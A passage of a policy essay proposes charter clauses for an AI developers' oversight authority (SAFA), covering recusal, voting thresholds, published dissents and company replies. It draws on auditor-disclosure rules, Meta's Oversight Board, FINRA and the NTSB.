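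Financial auditing has a partial remedy. A listed American company that changes its auditor must disclose any serious recent disagreement with the old one. It must also ask the old auditor to state in a letter whether the company's account is correct, and file that letter publicly. The company can still replace an auditor that challenges it, but it can't easily hide the disagreement. The accord's signatories could copy this rule without revealing technical secrets.

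Meta signed the accord two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. The two decisions may be consistent, because under the accord Meta picks its own auditor and answers to its own directors, whereas Meta's competitors would set SAFA's standards.

### Meta's Oversight Board

When Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether a post should stay up, Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta doesn't have to adopt them, but it must respond publicly within 60 days.

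A 2023 case shows how the two powers differ. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, saying that suspending them would be inconsistent with its policies. Cambodia's government had barred the board's members from the country, so Meta may also have feared retaliation. Meta did at least give a reason that outsiders could compare with its published rules.

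After five years the board counted more than 300 recommendations and said Meta had acted on about three quarters of them. That share is hard to interpret, because it counts a clearer sentence in a help page the same as a major change to an algorithm, and Meta may have planned some of the changes anyway. Still, a refusal from Meta is more informative than a broker's failure to admit fault, because Meta accepts most recommendations and readers have reason to ask what is different about the ones it rejects.

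The duty to reply works less well when Meta withholds information, because the board can't recommend changes to a programme it doesn't know about. In 2021 the board said the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them. Meta can also change its policies without consulting the board, as it did in January 2025 when it ended fact-checking in the US and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, the board complained that Meta had acted hastily. An AI board with a binding vote on each release would have the same weakness if the developer could rewrite the safety standard the board applies.

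The board's published decisions include the views of members who disagreed, but not their names. Anonymity protects a dissenter from pressure by the company. It also prevents researchers from comparing individual members' votes, as they have with the FDA's committees.

### Clauses for the authority's charter

SAFA's charter should set different recusal rules for writing general standards and for judging a particular company or model. Every founder has an interest in every general standard, so a strict recusal rule would exclude all the industry members whenever the authority wrote one. Founders could vote on standards if public members outnumbered them, as public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, and if smaller developers had a seat of their own. When the authority judges a particular company or model, that company, its investors and its direct rivals should leave the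 discussion, receive no confidential papers and cast no vote. The reviewed company should still be able to present its evidence, answer questions and challenge a member it thinks is biased. Someone from outside the industry should rule on the challenge.

The voting threshold has to work after those withdrawals. If the three founders withdraw from a board of nine, a two-thirds majority requires four of the six public members if it is based on votes cast, but all six if it is based on full membership. The charter should therefore count votes cast, set a quorum that excludes recused members, and specify whether a release can go ahead after a tied or failed vote. To avoid the kind of vacancies that disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, it should also let the public members fill any seat that stays empty for more than, say, 60 days.

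FINRA allows any member of a hearing panel to write a dissent, and SAFA could do the same. SAFA should publish the vote count, the recusals and any dissent with the finding, even when the finding clears the company. A company could ask to black out trade secrets, but it should not be able to change or remove the reasoning. If members fear retaliation, SAFA could withhold their names for a year or two and still let researchers study the votes later.

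A company should have 60 days to reply, and SAFA should publish the reply in full next to the finding. The company should state which facts it disputes and on what evidence, which requested records it is withholding and why, and what it will do about each recommendation and by when. SAFA could then grade the action taken, as the NTSB does, but it should record "no reply" separately from "inadequate reply". An independent expert should be able to read any record withheld as a trade secret and report whether it supports the company's objection.
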